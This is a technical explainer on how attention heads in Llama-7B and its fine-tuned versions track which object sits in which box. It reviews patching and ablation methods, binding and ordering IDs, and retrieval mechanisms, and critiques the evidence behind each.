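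Path patching on an undamaged model tends to miss backup heads, because they aren't contributing to the output. If the circuit is supposed to contain only the heads that Llama-7B normally uses, leaving them out is correct. But the gaps in the table could also come from heads that were active all along and fell below the cutoff. Repeating path patching after removing Group A, as Wang and colleagues did for their name-copying heads, would help separate the two explanations, but Prakash and colleagues don't report doing this.

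### The role of the MLP blocks

All of these tests left the MLP blocks running at every token, so the 72 heads are enough to move the information between tokens provided that all 32 MLP blocks process it as usual. An MLP block can't carry anything from "apple" to the final "the", so the claim about the route still holds. But the blocks might do other essential work, such as converting Group B's output into a form that Group A's queries can use.

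Evidence from other models suggests that MLP blocks matter. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP block except the first without much damage. When they removed all the MLP blocks after the first, the model began to prefer "John" to "Mary". In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found that 13 of the 45 components that accounted for most of the direct effect on the answer were MLP blocks.

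Including the MLP blocks would create a different problem, because the resulting circuit may not be specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit, by 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on how they found the circuits. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they examined in detail, the shared parts were mostly MLP blocks, and the few shared attention heads had general-purpose roles.

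A circuit made only of heads avoids most of that overlap, but it may not be specific to boxes either. Prakash and colleagues didn't test whether removing the 72 heads hurts performance on unrelated tasks. Some of the heads may just be good at copying words or following lists. If so, "entity-tracking heads" would be a misleading name for them, though the account of the boxes task could still be correct.

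### Would another kind of ablation give the same score?

The perfect faithfulness score comes from one method of disabling heads, and such scores can change a lot with the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the circuit from GPT-2 small, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. The tests varied whether whole heads or only the connections between them were ablated, whether activations were replaced with averages or with activations from another prompt, and whether token positions were treated separately. The same circuit scored above 100% with some combinations of these choices and below zero with others.

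Results also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on each prompt. The boxes study has a similar problem because accuracy measures only how often the right word ranks first. The circuit and the whole model both score 66%, but they might succeed on different prompts, or the circuit might be much less confident in its answers.

The disagreement is partly about what the circuit should explain. Mean ablation preserves information that is the same in every prompt, so the circuit it finds explains how the model selects one of the objects, but not how it predicts that an object comes next. Setting heads to zero would remove this shared information too, and would probably require a larger circuit.

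There is no obviously correct replacement for an ablated component's output. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes mean ablation as a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which checks a detailed hypothesis about what each part of a circuit does. But it reports that mean ablation gives more complete circuits than patching in activations from another prompt. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, and get smaller circuits that perform better. This suggests that some of the damage from mean ablation comes from the replacement itself, not from the loss of information.

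Prakash and colleagues report faithfulness only for mean ablation. Their score of 1.0 is therefore good evidence that these heads can perform the task under one reasonable test, but it isn't a precise measurement. Using the same method on several models makes their scores easier to compare, but models can still respond to it differently. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for a Python documentation task by patching in activations from altered prompts, then retested them with mean ablation. Accuracy fell to zero in Llama-3.2-3B, while a circuit of the same size in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 92%. So a lower faithfulness score in a fine-tuned model could mean that it uses additional heads, or could be partly because it tolerates mean ablation less well.

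## Do the heads pass on the object, the box label or a position?

Groups B and C mostly pass on the position of the correct object in the list, and Group A uses that position to fetch the object's name. Prakash and colleagues found this by copying activations between prompts designed so that each kind of information would produce a different answer. Group D didn't respond to any of their tests. A 2026 re-examination gives some support to this grouping but also shows that many heads in Group A don't fit the group's name well.

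Attention patterns show where a head reads from, but not what it copies. A Group B head attends from the final "the" to the second "F". It could be copying the letter F, the word "apple" (if an earlier head had brought it there), or the fact that the apple came first in the list. Any of these would help the model answer.

### Three pairs of prompts

The published example has three boxes, although the real prompts have seven. The original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X. The alternate prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The box it asks about depends on the test:

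| Test | Query box in the alternate prompt | Target answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object | B | cup |
| Label | Y | pot |
| Position | C | cross |

In each test, Prakash and colleagues patched the tested heads' outputs from the alternate prompt into the original one. Without patching, the right answer is "document".

In the object test, the question in the alternate prompt is about Box B, which holds the cup. If the heads carry the object, the patched run should output "cup", even though the original prompt doesn't mention a cup. If they carry the position, it should output "pot", the second object in the original list. If they carry the label B, the model couldn't use it to find an object, because the original prompt has no Box B.

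In the label test, the query in the alternate prompt is about Box Y, which isn't in that prompt's list. If the heads carry the label, patching them should make the model look up Box Y in the original list and output "pot". The alternate prompt has no correct answer, so the heads have no correct object or position to carry.

In the position test, the alternate prompt asks about Box C, which holds the third object. If the heads carry the position, the patched run should output "cross", the third object in the original list. If they carry the object, it would output "computer" instead.

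An answer of "cross" is particularly convincing. The word doesn't occur in the alternate prompt, so the patched activations can't contain it and must instead direct the rest of the model to it. It is also the wrong answer to the original question, so the model wouldn't give it if the patch had no effect. If the patch merely damaged the heads, the model might answer wrongly, but it wouldn't reliably name the third object.

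### Learning which heads to patch

Patching one head at a time would work badly here, because heads in the same group can compensate for changes to one another. Testing every combination is impractical, since Group A's 40 heads alone have about a trillion subsets. Desiderata-based component masking (DCM) instead finds a suitable combination by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments also used to train neural networks.

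Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. Three of its five authors also worked on the boxes study. A "desideratum" is a set of prompt pairs, each with a target answer that the model should give if researchers patch the right components. For one group of heads and one test, DCM works like this:

1. Give each head in the group a weight W between 0 and 1. Together, these weights are the mask.
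2. Run the model on an alternate prompt and save each head's output.
3. Run the original prompt, replacing each head's output with a mixture: W × its current output + (1 − W) × its saved output.
4. Calculate a loss, which measures how far the result is from what the researchers want, and adjust the mask slightly to reduce it. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with other pairs of prompts, then round every W to 0 or 1.

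A weight of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a weight of 0 patches it, so DCM selects the heads whose weights end up at 0. If it patches several heads, the later ones compute their current outputs from a residual stream that the earlier patches have already changed. This lets DCM find heads that work together.

Prakash and colleagues used this loss:

loss = −(logit of the target answer) + 0.01 × (sum over heads of 1 − W)

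The logit is the raw score that the model gives a word before it turns the scores into probabilities. The first term gets smaller as the target answer becomes more likely. The second term adds 0.01 for every fully patched head, which makes DCM less likely to select heads that make no difference.

Suppose patching a head raises the target's logit by 0.5. This lowers the loss by 0.5, while the penalty for patching adds only 0.01, so W moves towards 0. If patching raises the logit by only 0.005, the penalty is larger than the benefit and W moves towards 1.

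This penalty is very light. Raising a word's logit by 0.01 increases its odds by only about 1%, so DCM can select a head that contributes almost nothing. Its selections show which heads help produce the target, but not how much each one helps.

Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask for each test in each group, with two passes through 1,000 examples. They then patched the selected heads on 500 new examples and counted how often the model gave the target answer. They repeated this evaluation ten times with different samples.

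### Can one test select the wrong components?

Davies and colleagues used DCM to study arithmetic with variables in LLaMA-13B, a larger model from the same family as Llama-7B. Their prompts assign values to x and y and ask for the result of an operation such as x + y. They looked for the components that copy the value of x to the last token before the model does the calculation.

If these components are patched from a prompt with a different x, the model should give that prompt's answer. Patching them from a prompt with the opposite operation, such as subtraction instead of addition, should not change the answer, because x has the same value in both prompts.

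When Davies and colleagues trained a mask on the first requirement alone, it selected ten MLP blocks, mostly in late layers. Patching these blocks changed the answer as intended 93% of the time. But when only the operation differed, the model kept its original answer just 11% of the time. Davies and colleagues suggest that these blocks write the final result of the calculation, so patching them replaces the whole answer, not just the value of x.

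Training on both requirements selected nine attention heads and one MLP block, out of 1,640 components. Patching them met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82%. For multiplication, which wasn't in the training examples, the rates were 84% and 91%. That is good evidence that these ten components copy the variable's value whatever the operation.

Each mask in the boxes study had only one requirement, and none of the tests included a case where the answer should stay the same. This matters mainly for the object test, because any component that writes the final answer can pass it, whether or not it fetched the object. But path patching had already narrowed the search to attention heads with a measured effect on the answer, so these masks couldn't select late MLP blocks, as the first mask in LLaMA-13B wrongly did. The position test is harder to pass for the wrong reason, since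 its target isn't the correct answer to either prompt.

### What each group passes on

The object test selected all 40 heads in Group A. The position test selected five of the seven heads in Group B and 14 of the 20 in Group C. Prakash and colleagues therefore named Group A the Value Fetcher heads, Group B the Position Transmitter heads and Group C the Position Detector heads.

Group A can use position to find "apple" without a label to match. The activations at "apple" can contain information about its position in the list, and Groups B and C supply a matching position. These three tests don't show how the model represents that position.

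DCM replaces a head's output, so it shows what the head writes, not what determines where the head attends. For example, Group A's heads use a position to find the object, but they write the object itself. Similarly, Group C's heads mostly pass on a position, but the model must still use the label somewhere, because these heads attend from the second "F" to the matching "F" earlier in the text.

None of the three tests revealed what Group D's heads pass on, so the group's name, Structure Reader, describes only its attention pattern. In their slides, Prakash and colleagues call the group's function a mystery.

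The circuit does worse without these heads, so they affect the answer. They may carry something the tests weren't designed to detect. Or they may carry part of the position signal, but not enough to change the answer when patched alone. The earliest Group C heads don't depend on Group D, so they would still supply the original position.

The label test is also poorly suited to Group D, at least in the published example. Group D acts at the earlier mention of the query box, but the alternate prompt asks about Box Y without having mentioned it before, so that prompt has no corresponding token from which to take the activations.

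### Do the names fit individual heads?

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) returned to these names in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, which studies whether AI systems can work out what the parts of a circuit do. Four of the researchers had also worked on the original boxes study. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 a list of the heads in the circuit, 20 example prompts and tools for running experiments. For each head, the agent proposed hypotheses, tested them with its own experiments and wrote a description. A simpler system wrote its descriptions from a fixed set of experimental results.

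The list had 64 heads, counting a head once for each group it belongs to, compared with 72 in the original circuit. It left out two heads from Group B and six from Group C, which matches the number that the position test didn't select. So the re-examination had already excluded the heads in Groups B and C whose names had the least support.

Both systems described several Group A heads in ways that didn't consistently match the name "Value Fetcher". A language model's description is weak evidence by itself, so Haklay and colleagues then measured the behaviour of all 40 heads on 500 examples. They did this in three ways:

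- Attention: how often the head attends most strongly to the correct object. A good Value Fetcher should do this most of the time.
- Output: how often the head's output points to a wrong object from the prompt. They measured this with the logit lens, which converts an internal activation directly into scores for possible next words.
- Patching: how often replacing the head's output with its output from another prompt raises the probability of the correct object by at least 1%. If it does, the head was making the correct answer less likely.

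The heads differ greatly. These five show the range:

| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Output points to a wrong object | Patching helps the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| Layer 18, head 3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| Layer 21, head 3 | 72% | 26% | 3% |
| Layer 24, head 5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| Layer 14, head 13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads attend most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and all 12 are in layers 15 to 21. None of the 11 heads in layer 23 or later does so in more than 36%.

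The last two heads in the table fail in different ways. Head 5 of layer 24 often points to an object from the list, but usually the wrong one. It attends most to the correct object in 17% of examples, barely above the 14% expected from choosing among seven objects at random. It may be copying objects, but it doesn't reliably select the correct one. Head 13 of layer 14 almost never attends most to the correct object, and its output never points to a wrong one either, so it may not be copying objects.

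Some of the errors could come from earlier in the circuit. Llama-7B answers about a third of these prompts incorrectly, and if Group B supplies the wrong position, even a perfect Value Fetcher will fetch the wrong object. Such errors could explain why a head scores 72% on attention instead of 100%, but they can't explain a score of 17% or 2%. Haklay and colleagues don't report separate results for the prompts that the model got right.

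The patching results are less of a problem for the original account. Patching raised the probability of the correct object in at most 18% of examples for any of the 40 heads, so none of them regularly works against the correct answer. But Haklay and colleagues didn't count how often patching lowered that probability, so these figures don't show that every head usually helps.

DCM could still have selected all 40 heads because its penalty is light and it judges heads by their average effect over many prompts. A head that favours the correct object only slightly more often than chance can still raise the target's logit by more than 0.01 on average. The original result is therefore compatible with the new measurements, but "all 40 heads encode the object" means only that each head contributes something to the object's name. Perhaps only a dozen do so in the way the group's name suggests.

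This problem also occurs outside the boxes circuit. Earlier researchers had classified head 6 of layer 2 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

They also warn that agreement between an AI system and published research can be misleading. When they asked Claude about the boxes circuit without giving it any experimental results, it said it didn't know of such a circuit. But it guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one, in which late heads attend to the relevant statement and copy the object. In the answer they print, Claude doesn't mention passing on the object's position. So an agent that calls a head a Value Fetcher may just be making a sensible guess from the task. The position result is harder to guess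 and depends more on the patching experiments.

### Do the groups belong together?

Haklay and colleagues also tested the groups without using their names. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they swapped the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They did the same for the value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies. The average of the two changes is the distance between the heads:

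distance = ½ × (change after swapping queries and keys + change after swapping values and outputs)

They measured each change on 40 examples of the boxes task, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the sets diverge.

From these distances they calculated a silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of groups fits the data. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

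score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads. It can range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that heads are typically closer to their own group than to any other. These are the results for the boxes circuit:

| How the heads were grouped | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Published groups | 0.17 |
| Simpler system, average | −0.09 |
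| Agent, average | −0.13 |
| Random groups | −0.24 |

Random groups score below zero because the formula compares each head's own group with the nearest other group, which will often be closer by chance. The published groups score clearly higher than random groups, and higher than even the best groupings from the two AI systems (−0.09 and −0.08), so they reflect some real similarity between the heads.

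But 0.17 is a modest score. A head would get about 0.17 if its average distance were 0.25 to its own group and 0.30 to the nearest other group. We would expect a score this low if Group A contains both reliable fetchers and heads like the one in layer 14.

Depth may also account for part of the score. Group A is in layers 14 to 29, while the Position Detectors are in much earlier layers. A head from layer 4 might work badly in layer 24 because the residual stream there is different, even if the two heads had similar functions. Comparing against random groups doesn't rule this out, because they mix early and late heads. Random groups matched by layer would be a better comparison. Haklay and colleagues present the swap test only as a proof of concept.

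The test also can't confirm that the groups' names are accurate, because Group A would get the same score under any name. The evidence for the names comes from DCM, which measures the combined effect of the heads it selects. That supports the claim that Group A as a whole fetches the object, but not that any particular head in it does.

A head can also have several names. Head 23 of layer 11 has three because it is in Groups B, C and D. It uses the same weights at all three tokens, so the names may describe one general operation applied to different inputs. For example, the head might attend to whichever earlier token is most relevant to the current one and copy information about that token's place in the text. Testing this would require prompts other than lists of boxes, because the names describe only what the head does with those lists.

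## What is the position signal, and do models rely on it alone?

The position signal appears to be a count of the pairs listed so far, not of the tokens before the correct object. Studies of other models have found a similar signal, and moving it up or down the list changes the answer to match. But models don't rely on it alone. The signal is less precise around the middle of long lists, where other signals that identify the item in different ways matter more.

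### Altering the text

Prakash and colleagues tried to determine what the Position Transmitter heads count. They repeated the position test on the five heads that had passed it, using eleven alterations to the alternate prompt. Each time, they patched the heads' outputs into an ordinary seven-box prompt and measured how often the model named the target object.

For example, one altered prompt begins "There are a bunch of boxes containing objects", then lists seven boxes as usual and asks about the third. If the heads carry a count of pairs, the patched model should name the third object in the ordinary prompt. If they carry a count of tokens, the opening phrase should make the signal point too far down the list.

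| Alteration to the alternate prompt | Target named |
|---|---|
| No commas between pairs | 0.38 |
| Extra words between the object and its box | 0.38 |
| Comma after each object | 0.36 |
| Extra phrase at the start | 0.35 |
| Extra phrase at the end | 0.34 |
| Extra pair at the end | 0.31 |
| Extra pair at the start | 0.25 |
| Three more boxes named before the correct one | 0.20 |
| "Is not in" instead of "is in" for the correct box | 0.18 |
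| Box before object in the correct pair | 0.16 |
| Target from the wrong place in the list | 0.16 |

Extra words change the score little, which is evidence against the position signal being a count of tokens. An extra pair at the start lowers the score more. In the published example, the alternate prompt has eight pairs and asks about the fifth, but the target is the fourth object in the ordinary prompt, chosen without counting the extra pair. If the heads count pairs from the start, they should direct the model to the fifth object instead, and the score should fall. An extra pair at the end leaves the count unchanged, and the score falls less.

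Naming three extra boxes without any objects also lowers the score, so the heads may count boxes as well as complete pairs. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the pairs from the start of the text and also tracks how each object relates to its box, but they say more work is needed.

The evidence is weak, because the best score is only 0.38 and guessing among seven objects would give about 0.14. Even when the alteration is just a missing comma, the patched model usually names something other than the target. The last row of the table works as a control, because in the published example the prompt asks about the fifth box but the target is the sixth object. That row scores 0.16, so the scores of 0.16 and 0.18 above it are about the same as the score for a wrong target.

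The "is not in" result is also hard to interpret. In that prompt, the wheel is not in Box G and the question is what Box G contains, so there is no correct object whose position the heads could carry. Pair counting predicts that the model will name the fifth object when an extra pair is added at the start, so measuring how often it did so would have been a more direct test.

### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives stronger evidence that models number the things they read about. It uses short texts which say, for instance, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. When asked for Bob's city, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and answer "Bangkok".

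They propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, which they call a binding ID. The tag is a vector that the model adds to the residual stream at each of the two tokens:

stream at "Alice" = vector for Alice + name vector for ID 0

stream at "France" = vector for France + country vector for ID 0

Bob and Thailand get the vectors for ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country with the same ID.

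Researchers can estimate the difference between two ID vectors, though they can't observe either one by itself. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first country. The countries vary from text to text, so their meanings cancel out, leaving roughly the ID 1 vector minus the ID 0 vector. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap their IDs.

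LLaMA-30B normally chose the right country for 99–100% of questions. Swapping the countries' IDs reduced this to at most 3%, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the names' IDs instead had the same effect, but swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size had no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt also swapped the token positions that the model assigned to these activations for Alice and Bob, and the answers barely changed. So once the tags are in place, LLaMA-30B seems to match pairs by ID rather than by token position.

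New IDs made by mixing existing ones also worked, but when two were too similar, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two people. IDs transferred between tasks. In texts with three pairs, IDs from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for that task's own IDs and 33% for guessing.

Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model tested used binding IDs. But on one question-answering task, a model bound the two things directly to each other, without an ID.

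In the boxes task, such a tag could stand in for the box label, which the model hasn't yet read when it reaches "apple". The model can mark "apple" as part of the first pair, then give "F" the same mark when it reads "Box F".

### Ordering IDs

Binding experiments with two or three pairs show little about how a model represents the tag. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for the tag in Llama 2 7B using the circuit study's seven-box prompts. They collected the residual stream at the box label in the final sentence of each of 1,000 prompts, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

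In the middle layers, and most clearly in layer 8, the labels lined up along one direction by their place in the list, from first boxes at one end to seventh boxes at the other. Dai and colleagues call this position information the ordering ID.

To check that the model uses it, they took prompts that asked about the first box and moved the activation along this direction in equal steps:

x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

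x is the original activation and x* is the edited one. B projects an activation onto the directions found by the analysis, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole edit.

In one prompt the objects are, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Without an edit, the model answers "coffee". With edits of one to six steps along the direction, it answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". Dai and colleagues explain that it repeated the map and skipped the coat because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one. Across many prompts, the number of steps roughly matched how far down the list the answer moved. A gentler edit, which added the average difference between labels at two places in the list, gave similar results.

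They also separated order from token position more convincingly than the circuit study did. When they put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, the value along the direction hardly changed with the filler's length but still followed the order of the boxes. They then inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. If one step along the direction meant "a few tokens later", it should have moved the model to an "ah", but it still moved the model to the second object.

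The ordering ID also seems to depend little on what the text says about the pair. Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts to mention an apple and Box E without saying that one was in the other. The values for objects and boxes were still strongly correlated, though slightly less than before. This makes it more likely that the low "is not in" score in the circuit study came from asking a question with no answer, not from a change in the count.

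Group C's heads write to the label in the final sentence, and Group B's heads read from it. Editing the ordering ID at that label had the largest effect in layers 7 to 15, which overlap with the layers of both groups. The layer ranges come from different models, Llama 2 for the edits and the original Llama for the heads, but Dai and colleagues found the same direction in FLoat-7B, which shares its base with the other models in the circuit study. They did not trace which heads create or use the signal.

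### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how a model could turn an ordering ID into a word. Four of the eight authors had also worked on the boxes circuit. They call the process a lookback, and it has three parts:

- The payload is the information that the model will need later, such as the name of a drink.
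- The address is a tag stored in the same residual stream as the payload.
- The pointer is a copy of the tag at the later token where the model needs the payload.

An attention head computes its query from the pointer at the later token and its key from the address at the earlier token. The pointer and the address come from the same source, so the query and key match, and the head attends to the earlier token and copies its payload. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues suggest that models learn this because they process a text before any question about it appears, so it is useful to tag everything first and retrieve only what a question requires.

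Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer to the question is "coffee". A second story uses new drinks and reverses the order of the characters and containers, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the drink that comes first.

They ran the second story, saved the residual stream at the last token, and patched it into the run on the first story. They did this separately at each layer, for 80 pairs of stories:

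- At layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". The second story doesn't mention beer, so the patch carried "the first drink" and not a name, and the model applied that to the story it was reading.
- After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. By then the last token contained the drink itself, and the patch replaced the answer.

Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the pointer to fetch the payload. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues also found evidence for lookbacks in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

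The boxes circuit fits this description well. Group B brings the pointer, the position of the correct object, to the final "the". The matching tag at "apple" is the address, and the word "apple" is the payload. Group A's heads match the pointer to the address and copy the word. The answer "beer" corresponds to the position test used with DCM to name Group B, and "tea" corresponds to the object test used to name Group A.

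Group C may perform an earlier lookback. Its heads attend from the second "F" to the first, so the letter could serve as both pointer and address, with the position in the list as the payload. In the stories, the model similarly starts by using the character and the container to retrieve the drink's ordering ID. But this correspondence is only an inference. The story experiments patched all or part of the residual stream, not individual heads, and they used two drinks, so the position could only be "first" or "second".

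### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Longer lists complicate this account. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of related items and found that models combine three kinds of retrieval:

- Positional retrieval uses the place of the group in the list. ("Give me what is in the second group.")
- Lexical retrieval uses the item named in the question. ("Give me what goes with Ann.")
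- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer from the answer to itself. ("Give me the item that this pointer came from.")

The positional kind is the one that uses ordering IDs, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also describes it.

To tell the three apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts in which each would lead to a different answer. In the original text of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They patched the last token's residual stream from the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

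| What the patch carries | Answer to the original text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| Lexical signal: Ann | ale |
| Reflexive signal: a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

A reflexive pointer is easy to confuse with the answer itself. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text doesn't mention. Patching at the same layer no longer made the model give the second text's answer, but patching one layer later made it answer "cod". So the earlier signal was a pointer that only works if the item is in the original text.

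Models need this mechanism because each token receives information only from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the stream at "tea" can contain Tim's name, so lexical retrieval can find what Tim loves. It can't find who loves tea, because the stream at "Tim" contains nothing about tea. To make that possible, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" into the stream at "tea" while processing the sentence. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

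Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. They ran two of the models on all ten tasks and the others on two tasks. With 20 groups, the answer depended almost entirely on position at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the position that the patch carried, so the model still represented the position, but only roughly.

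When the position signal was weak, models relied on lexical and reflexive retrieval instead. Reflexive retrieval mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and lexical retrieval when it came last. This is as expected, since information can move only from earlier tokens to later ones.

The 20% figure comes from an experiment in which the three signals point to different items. In ordinary text they all point to the same item, so the figure doesn't mean that models get 80% of these questions wrong. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the position signal and one of the others point to the same item, the model consistently chose that item.

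They also wrote a formula for how the signals combine. It gives each item i in the list a score:

score of i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval favour the positions i_P, i_L and i_R, respectively. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on i_P. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour exactly one item. The three weights set how much each signal matters, and the lexical and reflexive weights can vary with the place in the list.

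Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted this formula to the patched outputs of Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians. They compared its predictions with the model's actual probabilities on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula scored 0.95 on average. A version that always predicted the item at position i_P scored 0.44, slightly worse than assigning every item the same probability (0.50), because confident wrong predictions lower the score more than undecided ones.

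These scores compare averages over 150 patched runs for each combination of positions. They are good evidence that all three signals matter overall, but they don't measure how well the formula would predict a single answer.

The positional signal weakens in the middle of a list as the number of groups grows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this in lists of 3 to 20 groups, even when they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences so that all the texts had the same length. Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler also nearly erased the signal in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

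### Does the design of the model matter?

How much a model relies on position also depends on how its attention heads receive token positions. Most open models have used rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. Newer designs often vary RoPE between layers or leave it out of some layers.

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the three-way test on 22 models and 29 tasks. Among answers attributable to one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for the largest share in all 13 models that apply RoPE uniformly, while lexical or reflexive retrieval did in all nine hybrid models. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

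These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same training but different designs. One was a hybrid that used RoPE only in its local layers, where tokens attend only to nearby tokens. Its ratio of positional answers to lexical or reflexive answers was about half the standard model's. Adding local layers while keeping RoPE everywhere did not have this effect, so it is fairly likely that the design itself causes the shift.

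In these small models, lexical retrieval accounted for 57% of answers on the boxes task even in the standard design, compared with 18% for position. But in this version the model has to name the box an object is in, so the answer comes last in the pair, where lexical retrieval works. In the circuit study, the model has to name the object, which comes first.

### What this means for the seven-box circuit

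The word order in the circuit study rules out simple lexical retrieval, which agrees with the results for Groups B and C. But reflexive retrieval is still possible, and the study's tests could easily have missed it.

In its published example, the two prompts have no objects in common. If the heads carried a reflexive pointer to the cup in the alternate prompt, patching it into the original would do nothing, because the original contains no cup. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models fell back on position alone when the item named by the lexical or reflexive signal was missing from the text. So the position test may have made position look more dominant than it is in ordinary prompts. The test still shows that the selected heads carry position, but it doesn't rule out that they carry other signals too.

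Group D could be passing on a reflexive pointer. Its heads could copy the pointer from "apple" to the first "F", and Group C could then bring it to the second "F". The reflexive signal takes a similar route in Gemma-2-2B. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the item in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it, accuracy fell to 6%. The pointer explanation is only a guess for Llama-7B, but it would explain why Group D affects the answer without passing any of the three tests. Prompt pairs that contain the same objects in a different order could test it.

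Seven pairs are also enough for the positional signal to start to become imprecise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the seven-box studies, including the one by Dai and colleagues, found position with "low faithfulness", meaning that position alone often failed to predict the patched answer. The highest score in the altered-text tests, 0.38, is consistent with this. The circuit can still have a faithfulness score of 1.0 because that score doesn't depend on what the heads carry.

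If blurring causes a large share of Llama-7B's mistakes on the boxes task, the model should do best on the first and last boxes, and when it gets a middle box wrong, it should usually name an object from a neighbouring box. Comparing these errors before and after fine-tuning would help show whether arithmetic training sharpens the position signal or strengthens something else.

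## Is the same circuit at work after fine-tuning?

The circuit is mostly the same after fine-tuning. The attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track entities still account for much of the performance on this task in its three fine-tuned versions, and they seem to play the same roles there. But the two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic also rely on heads outside that circuit, some of which probably already helped Llama-7B.

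On their project page, Prakash and colleagues write that in the arithmetic models "the same circuit is present, but with additional components". "The same circuit" could mean that the same heads matter, that those heads perform the same functions, or that the circuit has gained no new heads. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a head could stay important but start to carry different information, or keep its function while dozens of other heads begin to perform it too.

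### Running the old circuit in the new models

To test whether the same heads matter after fine-tuning, Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated every head in each fine-tuned model except the 72 from Llama-7B. They did not adjust the list for the new models.

| Model | Whole model, % correct | Llama-7B circuit alone, % correct | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 0.97 |
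| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 0.88 |

For Goat-7B, faithfulness is 73 / 82 = 0.89. Random circuits of the same size got at most 1% right in any of the models, so the heads in the original circuit still matter. In Vicuna-7B, they account for nearly all of the model's performance, which is unsurprising because training on conversations hardly changed its score.

For the arithmetic models, a faithfulness of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks. If training had left the old circuit unchanged and all the improvement had come from elsewhere, the circuit would still get 66% right in Goat-7B. The full model gets 82%, so the faithfulness would be 66 / 82 = 0.80. The real figure is about halfway between 0.80 and 1. The old circuit accounts for seven of the 16 percentage points of accuracy that Goat-7B gained, and six of the 16 that FLoat-7B gained.

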